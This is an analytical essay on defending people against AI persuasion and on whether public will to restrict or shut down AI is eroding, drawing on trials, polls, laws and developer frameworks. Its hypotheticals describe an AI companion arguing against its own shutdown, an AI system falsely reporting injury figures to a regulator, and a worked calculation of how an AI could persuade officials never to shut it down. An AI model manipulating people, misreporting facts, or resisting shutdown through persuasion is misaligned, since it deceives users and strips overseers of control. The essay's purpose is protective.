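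Another suggestion there was to study long-term effects on real people by copying an experiment in which economists paid randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and measured how they changed. One participant thought researchers should do this soon, because in a few years they might not be able to find people willing to live without AI. Such a study would also take much longer than a company usually waits before releasing a model, so millions of people would already have used the product by the time the results were available.

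### Labels, sources and limits on contact

One simple protection is to tell people when they are talking to an AI. The European Union's AI Act includes such a rule. Burtell and Woodside, writing when it was only a proposal, doubted that it would be enough, because people can be persuaded by something they know is an AI. The evidence supports them, since labelling messages as AI-generated does not reliably reduce their influence, and users of AI companions already know what they are talking to. Disclosure is more useful against fake accounts that make an unpopular view look popular.

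Provenance tools would show where a claim came from. In Forethought's design, a reader could tap on a claim to see the chain of citations behind it, the original data and how reliable each link is. The tool would also look for circular citations, where seemingly independent sources rely on one another. This could help the regulator whose AI system falsely reported three injuries a year. If someone outside that system were still collecting figures, she would see that all the reassuring reports came from her AI system. Provenance tools would do little for a regulator who knew the true number of injuries and no longer minded it.

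Limiting contact would address attachment more directly, but it conflicts with how some companies make money. The developers of Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, designed it to maximise the number of exchanges in a conversation. According to figures that Burtell and Woodside cite, its conversations averaged 23 exchanges, compared with nine in text conversations between people. A time limit might also have to be very strict. In the British trial of warmer and colder chatbots, five to ten minutes each weekday was enough to produce attachment within a month. A limit that low would rule out most tutoring and ordinary work. It could apply only to companion chatbots, but people can become attached to assistants too.

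### Teaching people to resist

Two recent trials tested whether preparation helps people resist an AI persuader. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 3,208 Americans talked to a model trying to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that AI can present information selectively and that people can instruct it to persuade. One experiment used GPT-4.1 to argue about housing policy, and the other used Grok 4.5 on fifteen political questions.

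The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48 per cent when the percentage reductions are averaged across topics. On a 100-point scale, people who saw no warning shifted by about 8 points on average, and the warning reduced that shift by only about 2 points. The warning clearly helped, but the 48 per cent figure may overstate how much persuasion it prevented.

Telling people which side the AI would argue for gave no detectable extra protection. The warning did not noticeably reduce general trust in AI, so people seem to have become more careful without rejecting the technology. However, the researchers measured views straight after a single conversation. A person who saw the same warning every morning for five years might stop reading it, and years of good advice from her assistant would give her a reason to ignore it.

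*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a more demanding lesson. Some participants played a language model in training by predicting words, imitating example answers and choosing the replies that would earn the highest reward. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then dealt with an AI that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or recommended a hotel it had been set up to favour.

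The lesson reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent. If half of untrained people were persuaded, about 37 per cent of trained people would be. The true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 65 per cent.

The lesson also seemed to make people less likely to donate to charity. A defence that makes people harder to persuade of anything makes their mistakes harder to correct, as well as protecting their sound beliefs. A voter trained in this way might reject an AI system's honest warning that another AI system was dangerous. Trained people who did pay gave more to the charity and less to the AI that offered no reason, which hints that the lesson helped them tell good requests from bad ones. But this is weak evidence, because the comparisons include only people who had already been persuaded to pay.

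Inoculation, based on a theory the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961, exposes people to weakened versions of manipulative arguments so that they recognise the real ones. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a review of many studies, which found that the protection extends to arguments the lesson did not cover. Researchers have also shown about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second inoculation videos on tactics such as scapegoating and false dichotomies. An AI companion that is affectionate for years and slightly favours one view uses no such tactic, so an inoculated person may have nothing to recognise.

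### The arithmetic of a manipulation filter

People may not be able to stay alert all the time, but an AI system could check everything they read. Suppose that 1 per cent of the messages someone receives are manipulative, and that a filter catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

Out of 10,000 messages, 100 are manipulative. The filter flags 90 of those and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 15 per cent of the 585 flagged messages are manipulative. Someone who reads 100 messages a day would get about six warnings, usually five of them false, and would probably start to ignore them.

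A message the filter flags is still about 15 times as likely as an average one to be manipulative, and an unflagged message is about a tenth as likely. How useful the warnings are depends mainly on how common manipulation is and how often the filter raises false alarms.

| Messages that are manipulative | Harmless messages wrongly flagged | Flagged messages that are manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
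| 1% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 65% |
| 10% | 5% | 67% |

Cutting the false alarm rate by 90 per cent makes most of the warnings correct. Requiring two filters to agree would also help. If their errors were independent, about 77 per cent of the messages that both flagged would be manipulative, although together they would catch only 81 per cent of the manipulative messages. But the filters would probably share many errors, especially if they were built on the same model.

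The example also assumes that manipulators don't adapt. A manipulator who can run the filter could write a hundred versions of a message and send only those that pass. The filter might then catch far fewer than 90 per cent of the messages that matter most, while still flagging harmless messages at the same rate.

Checking everything is expensive too. Forethought estimated that highlighting misleading rhetoric in an hour's reading could take 3 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. This would cost at least a dollar at 2025 prices, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars with better models. Checking a widely read article once and sharing the result with all its readers would be much cheaper, but that doesn't work for private conversations with an AI companion, which only one person reads.

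### Deciding what counts as manipulation

The arithmetic rests on the assumption that every message either is or isn't manipulative. Suppose an AI companion tells its user that it would miss her if the government shut it down. The message deceives her if the companion has no feelings, but it may be an honest appeal that she ought to consider if the companion does. Nobody can label the message correctly for the filter without first settling whether AI systems can be conscious.

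A filter for emotional language would have a different problem, since honest writing can be emotional. The mother of a patient injured by a hospital's AI system may write an angry, one-sided letter to the regulator, while the system's own report is calm and full of figures. The filter would flag her letter even though it is more honest than the report.

Manipulation can also lie in a pattern across messages rather than in any single one. If an assistant is given ten news stories to summarise each week and always leaves out the one most critical of AI, all of its summaries could still be accurate. A filter that checks one message at a time would find nothing wrong. To detect the slant, someone would have to compare many summaries with the original stories, preferably across many users.

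### Training a detector against a manipulator

In *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, Davidson (2023) proposes a four-step method for finding manipulative techniques before AI systems use them on the public. One danger he has in mind is a popular chatbot that subtly turns its users against people who work on AI safety.

1. In a secure facility, developers train a "persuader" to convince people of statements that the developers already know to be true or false. The persuader may manipulate people if that works.
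2. An "analyser" studies the conversations and describes the techniques in terms that people can understand.
3. A "detector" learns to recognise those techniques.
4. The persuader tries again, now against people who have the detector's help. The process repeats until it stops finding new techniques.

Developers would then release the detector and keep the persuader locked up. They would repeat the process for each new generation of AI, so the detector would already have seen most of the tricks a new model might invent. People could check samples of the detector's work because they would understand what it was looking for. Davidson also hopes to find persuasion techniques that work much better for true claims than for false ones, as sound deductive reasoning does, and to train AI advisers to rely on them.

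He suggests that a detector might report that a technique is three times as likely to come from a deceptive AI as from a truthful one. But if 1 in 100 statements in that setting is deceptive, seeing the technique raises the chance of deception to only about 3 in 100, so the detector would need to combine many such clues.

Davidson's October 2022 draft lists several limitations of the method. It would not work against superintelligent AI, and some techniques may be too complicated for people to understand. A system might also use tricks in the real world that never came up in the laboratory. The detector would miss manipulation by omission, such as never mentioning anything good about a group, although averaging a model's statements about different groups could reveal it.

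The research itself could be dangerous. A commenter on the published essay pointed out that it would give people reliable techniques for deceiving others, and could think of nobody to trust with them. Criminals, autocrats and advertisers would want them, and it might be impossible to train the public to resist a trick without revealing it. Davidson acknowledged the risk of a leak before defences were ready. Whether that risk is worth taking depends partly on whether simple, powerful tricks exist. If evolution has already made people resistant to such tricks, the research would find little that criminals could use, but people would also have less to learn from the detector.

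Dai asked whether the method could work for philosophy, where there is no list of statements that everyone knows to be true or false. This matters for the will to resist because the persuader could practise on facts about chemistry or history, but nobody could tell it whether "people should be able to shut down any AI system" was true or false.

### Whether people could trust the filter

A filter that people rely on would itself strongly influence what they believe. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes two ways this could go wrong. In "epistemic misalignment", a tool steers people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing, because its developers had no reliable measure of accuracy to train it on. In "trust lock-in", a tool becomes popular before it deserves to, then stays popular by recommending itself and criticising its rivals. A company that sells both an AI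 companion and a filter would also have an incentive to let the companion's messages through.

Forethought recommends open tools that outsiders can audit, so that people can inspect them to settle disputes about which to trust. Public-interest groups could afford to test other people's filters, even if they may not be able to afford to build the best one. One model for winning trust across political divides is Community Notes on the social network X, which attaches a correction to a post only if many readers from across the political spectrum find the correction helpful. This protects against a partisan filter, but not against a mistake that all sides share, and most people might come to view AI too favourably.

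Barnes thought that filters could protect people from very persuasive AI if people adopted trustworthy ones before it arrived. Early adoption increases the risk of lock-in, but Forethought doubts that waiting would help, because some tool will have the advantage of being first no matter when people start using such tools.

A filter also protects only people who want one. Dai's dogmatic user could set her filter to block every argument against her cause. A voter who has come to trust her AI companion may see the filter as an insult to a friend and turn it off. This makes filters better at preventing a change of values than at reversing one.

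### Slower decisions and independent advice

Institutions can protect a decision even if some of the people making it have been manipulated. The shutdown law, for example, might have required two referendums a year apart before anyone could repeal it.

The persuasion experiments give some reason to think a delay would help, since most of the effect of a single conversation disappeared within months. In the earlier example of a 10-point shift, the law would have regained most of its lost support by the second vote. But a delay helps only if the persuasion stops, and an AI companion that talked to voters every day would have another year to persuade them.

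Delay can be dangerous when an AI system has to be stopped quickly. A sensible rule would therefore let people shut systems down quickly but make them wait before giving up the power to do so. Many constitutions similarly protect basic rights by making them harder to repeal than ordinary laws. The drawback is that people would also have to wait when they had a good reason to change the law, such as discovering that AI systems suffer.

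Consulting several advisers helps only if they reach their conclusions independently. Suppose a minister has three advisers, each right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 97 per cent of the time. If all three ask the same AI model and repeat its answer, the majority is right only as often as the model. A government could require some advisers to work without AI, or at least to use models from different developers. Advisers without AI would be slower and might be less accurate on technical questions, so officials would be tempted to stop consulting them.

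Human deliberation could help check the public's values as well as its beliefs. Officials could hold a deliberative poll on a proposed repeal, without any use of AI. If participants supported repeal much less than the general public did, that would be a reason to look for manipulation. If they supported it just as much, the public might have changed its mind for good reasons, or years of contact with AI might already have shaped the participants' values in ways that a few days of discussion may not undo.

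### What the law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, is the most direct law against AI manipulation. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to make one they would not otherwise have made. The technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate provision bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

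The European Commission's guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy. Advertising and political argument can therefore remain lawful. But a gradual change in values would be hard to prosecute. A court would have to find a manipulative technique in years of friendly conversation, show that it had changed a voter's decision, and treat the result as significant harm even if the voter said she was happy with her vote.

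The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to addressing the value-change argument. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories with the most advanced models must assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation here includes the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations, or among people who make high-stakes decisions. A company could therefore have to deal with the risk before anyone had identified a victim.

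American law on deceptive advertising offers a different approach, but Burtell and Woodside note a gap in it. The Federal Trade Commission ignores "puffery", such as a claim to be the best product ever, presumably because customers know not to take it seriously. But they might believe such a claim if it came from an assistant they had trusted for years. Letting people sue over deception could also make companies more careful, but only if users discovered that they had been deceived.

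### What developers have promised

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. The company has since run experiments in which a model discussed public policy, finance or health with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. Kowal and colleagues counted only attempts at manipulation, and this result is a reason to measure success as well.

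OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the list of dangerous capabilities tracked under its Preparedness Framework, which concentrates on severe harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may work well against a campaigner who breaks the rules. But after the change, even a very high level of persuasive ability could not by itself trigger the framework's safeguards.

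Promises by leading companies also don't bind anyone else. Burtell and Woodside warn that anyone with enough computing power can run an openly released model, and that a thief could copy a stolen one across the internet. Such models can be persuasive too, as Hackenburg and colleagues showed by training a small one. People who relied on products from companies that kept their promises would still need some defence against other models.

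## Whether the will to resist AI is weakening, and whether it could recover

People need such defences more urgently if opposition to AI is already weakening. American polls up to late 2026 show little sign that it is. Concern about AI rose sharply in 2023 and has stayed high, and in November 2026 dozens of communities voted to restrict the data centres that AI runs on. But much of this opposition is about jobs and electricity bills, and it is weaker evidence of how people would respond to much more persuasive systems.

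### What repeated polls found

Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the results. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers a question on whether AI does more harm than good, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about regulation and data centres twice in one year.

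| Answer | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (McClain and Park) | 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023 | 52% in June 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 65% in February–March 2026 | 68% in June–July 2026 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg) | 49% in February–March 2026 | 61% in June–July 2026 |

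The small rise in support for regulation could be due to chance, but the rise in opposition to data centres almost certainly isn't. Overall concern in Pew's surveys has been steady since 2023, but it rose from 42 to 55 per cent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 per cent among those aged 50 to 64. Young adults use AI more than people over 50 do, so their growing concern would be surprising if using AI made people more accepting of it.

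Support for slowing AI down is harder to track because pollsters have changed the question. In July 2023, 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8 per cent to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Later polls asked whether AI was advancing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 per cent thought so in February 2026, and YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent in May. A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published in October, found 64 per cent. The two polls from early 2026 are 8 points apart, and so are the 2023 and October polls, so these numbers don't show a decline.

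CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few Americans in a September poll wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the country had to compete with China. The October poll has the answer closest to the will to resist. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) says about 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That is easy to agree with when it requires no sacrifice, and none of these questions covers whether people should be able to shut down an AI system they rely on.

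However, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that the share of people who say AI makes them feel worried has fallen over three years, to around four in ten. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* instead reports that the share of voters who were extremely or very worried rose 7 points in two years, to 63 per cent in December 2025. Whether worry is rising or falling seems to depend on how pollsters ask about it.

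### Heavy users and non-users

People who use AI a lot think better of it. In the summer of 2026, Annenberg found that 29 per cent of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years, compared with 54 per cent of people who had not used it in the past month. The gap had widened from 12 points in the spring, when the figures were 34 and 46 per cent.

This may be evidence that using AI wins people over, but people's opinions of AI also affect whether they use it. The Next Web (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 51 per cent of American adults did not use chatbots, and 60 per cent of those said it was because they weren't interested. The gap in opinion between heavy users and non-users can also widen because people move between the groups. Suppose 34 of 100 heavy users and 46 of 100 non-users expect harm, and then ten of the worried heavy users give up AI. Now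 27 per cent of heavy users and 51 per cent of non-users expect harm, so the gap has doubled from 12 to 24 points without anyone changing their mind. Something like this may have happened in the Annenberg survey, which interviewed mostly the same people both times. The number of heavy users fell from 546 to 483 and the number of non-users rose from 195 to 253, while the share of all respondents who expected harm barely changed.

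Age does not explain the gap. Older people use AI less and expect less harm from it, so the gap would probably be larger among people of the same age. But heavy users may also differ in their jobs, income or interest in technology, and a survey cannot adjust for every such difference.

Even if using AI makes people more optimistic about it, it may not make them less willing to restrict it. In the same survey, 63 per cent of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, against 71 per cent of non-users. This gap matters more to the value-change argument than the gap in optimism, because someone can expect AI to do a lot of good and still want people to control it.

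### What people have done

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens rather than officials began more than half of the measures, and that a campaign group estimated technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that estimate is even roughly right, a lot of paid campaigning failed to persuade voters.

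But it failed on a question that affects voters' own bills and surroundings, where people have the most reason to be careful. In an August survey described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. When asked why, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs, while only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Many of the measures were also narrow, such as a limit on sites that use more than 25 megawatts or a 180-day pause. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, warns against treating these votes as opposition to AI research.

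A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, with a companion in the House, would pause work on AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process was running. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Both versions are still in committee. Some states have already passed AI laws, and the architects of those in Colorado and California won seats in Congress in November. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) also reports that two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good.

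People who build AI have objected too. Employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, and by October company leaders were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In a small survey of 103 AI researchers, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), almost four in ten wanted the most advanced systems slowed. We can infer little from this survey about the people who could stop a system, because the sample is small and only loosely connected to the leading companies.

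### Whether this counts against the argument

All this is good evidence that AI has not yet removed Americans' will to resist it. Hundreds of millions of people had used chatbots by 2026, and the expected drop in opposition did not appear. Proponents can reply that their argument is about stronger systems and longer relationships. A system that had advised someone for ten years might remove that person's will to resist, which today's chatbots have not been designed to do.

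The reply is fair, but it makes the argument harder to test. If rising opposition only shows that AI is still too weak, and falling opposition shows that the change has begun, no poll could count against the argument. Proponents could avoid this by saying in advance what they expect to see first. They could reasonably predict that support for human control will fall first among long-term users of AI companions. If such people had used much more capable companions for several years and still wanted human control as much as before, the argument would be much weaker.

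Present opposition to AI may be less secure than its size suggests, because some of the reasons people give for it could be addressed without changing their values. For example, someone who opposes AI because of her electricity bill may stop once a company pays the bill. This makes a bargain with the public seem more likely than a corruption of its values.

### Whose will matters

A large majority wants AI slowed, but this has not slowed it much. In 2023, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the poll on slowing AI showed "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion", according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. President Trump has since opposed a slowdown. If officials won't act on what the public wants, an AI system gains little by persuading the public. Kokotajlo accordingly imagined persuasion tools ruining shared judgment "in the relevant places",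 meaning AI projects and governments. He added that the community working on AI risk might break up or get worse at finding the truth, which would take even less persuasion.

How much persuasion an AI system needs to avoid being shut down depends on the rule for stopping it as well as the number of people involved. Suppose five people can decide whether to shut a system down, and the system has a 30 per cent chance of convincing each of them never to do so.

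| Rule | Whom the system must convince | Its chance if the five decide independently | Its chance if all five follow the same adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of them can shut it down | All five | 0.2% | 30% |
| Three must agree to shut it down | At least three | 16% | 30% |
| All five must agree to shut it down | At least one | 83% | 30% |

Letting any one of the five people act alone gives by far the best protection, but nearly all of that protection disappears if they all get their advice from the same AI. The rule also means that one nervous or malicious person could shut down a system that hospitals depend on.

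In an electorate of millions, chance differences between individuals average out, so the outcome depends on the share of people who change sides. If 66 per cent of voters support a shutdown law, about a quarter of those supporters would have to switch before it lost its majority. With the five officials, a system could succeed by finding one gullible person if they all had to agree. With an electorate, it would need to reach people on a huge scale, which would give journalists and campaigners more chances to notice.

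Developers can stop their own systems faster than anyone else can, but they can't stop other developers' systems. An AI might need to convince only a few managers to keep one particular system running. AI development in general might continue without the AI convincing anyone, as long as one capable company wanted to carry on.

The public still matters because it can replace officials, although well-funded groups can also help do that. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future, a funding network that wants light regulation, spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who designed New York's AI law, in a June primary. A rival group that favours regulation spent $15 million supporting him, so spending alone does not explain his defeat. Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed for Congress, 41 won, but many were in safe seats and would have won anyway. These contests show that oversight could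 weaken because officials who want to restrict AI lose office, even if their values have not changed.

### What would let opposition return

In Gallup's polling, opposition to AI has already fallen and recovered once. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good dropped 9 points between 2023 and 2025, then rose 8 points in a single year. The recovery is encouraging, but Pew found hardly any dip over the same period, and nothing suggests that AI persuasion caused the fall.

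Visible harm is the most likely cause of a recovery. NDTV Profit links growing concern about AI in 2026 to the fight over data centres and a series of hacks that used AI. Harm could restore the will to resist in people who were falsely reassured or indifferent, but probably not in those whose values had changed.

People also need sources of information that AI does not control. Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, told Capital B that when he knocked on doors, people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. People can understand an electricity bill or a neighbour's job loss without AI. Without help from another AI, they might find it much harder to see harm from a system that manages a country's finances or research.

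Adults who do not use chatbots could sustain opposition to AI, as communities with little interest in a fashion often outlast it. This group includes about half of American adults, but it may shrink, and many of its members use products that contain AI without realising it. New generations could also rebel against an attachment to AI that their parents took for granted. They would first need to encounter some arguments against AI control, and whoever ran the AI systems that taught them would have some influence over whether they did.

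### What could stop opposition from mattering

Each of these routes takes time, and opposition will come too late if it returns after people have lost the means to act. One way they could lose those means is by becoming dependent on AI, since they may be unable to switch off a system they cannot replace, like the one that managed the hospitals' medicines. If AI also controls what people learn, they may never find out that they had a reason to switch it off.

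Laws can also outlast the opinions behind them. In 2025, some Republicans in Congress tried to ban state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate rejected the plan, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). Under such a ban, a state whose voters turned against AI in the second year would have had to wait eight years or persuade Congress to change the law. Opponents of AI can also use long-lasting laws. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that bans the largest water-using data centres for ten years and that only a public vote can reverse.

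The November votes show how opposition can have less effect when it comes late. In many places, state law protects projects that officials approved before the vote. National Law Review suggests that existing sites may become more valuable because the new limits reduce competition. Praveen Agrawal, a banking executive, told NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) that capacity already under construction should keep AI models improving through 2028. He may be wrong about the date, but voters who object to a technology are usually responding to decisions made several years earlier. If AI advances quickly, it could pass the point of no return during that delay.

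### What could be measured in advance

Interviewing the same people repeatedly would give the earliest warning. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer of 2026. Tracking changes in each person's answers let it estimate that opposition to data centres had risen by between 9 and 16 points. Comparing the two full samples as if they contained different people gave a wider range of 7 to 17. Even so, the survey could not have reliably detected a 2-point fall in support for regulation. If support fell by that much every year, a survey of this size would probably take two or three years to detect the decline. Researchers would also have to ask about the power to shut down AI systems, including useful ones, because worry about jobs could hide a loss of support for that power.

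Researchers comparing people who are exposed to AI with people who are not should group them by how much they used it at the start, and keep those groups fixed. Users who quit because they were worried would then still count as users, so their quitting could not create a false gap between the groups. It would be better still to follow people from before they first use an AI companion. If their support for human control was steady until then and fell afterwards, while it stayed the same among similar people without a companion, that would be a serious warning. A randomized trial would be more convincing, for the same reasons as in studies of loneliness and attachment.

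Neither kind of survey would reveal much about a few officials or engineers, so researchers should also record how often institutions use their powers to correct AI. The new Congress is one place to do this. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey promised so many subpoenas that technology executives would need "to plant new forests". Researchers can track how many subpoenas committees actually issue, what companies hand over and whether any system changes as a result.

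A raw count of interventions could mislead, because regulators should intervene less as systems get safer. Comparing interventions with known serious failures would be better. If a regulator acted on 10 of 20 failures one year and 10 of 40 the next, the count would stay the same but the response rate would halve. The regulator might have lost the will to act, or it might only be short of staff. Interviews with the people who decided not to intervene would help to tell which.
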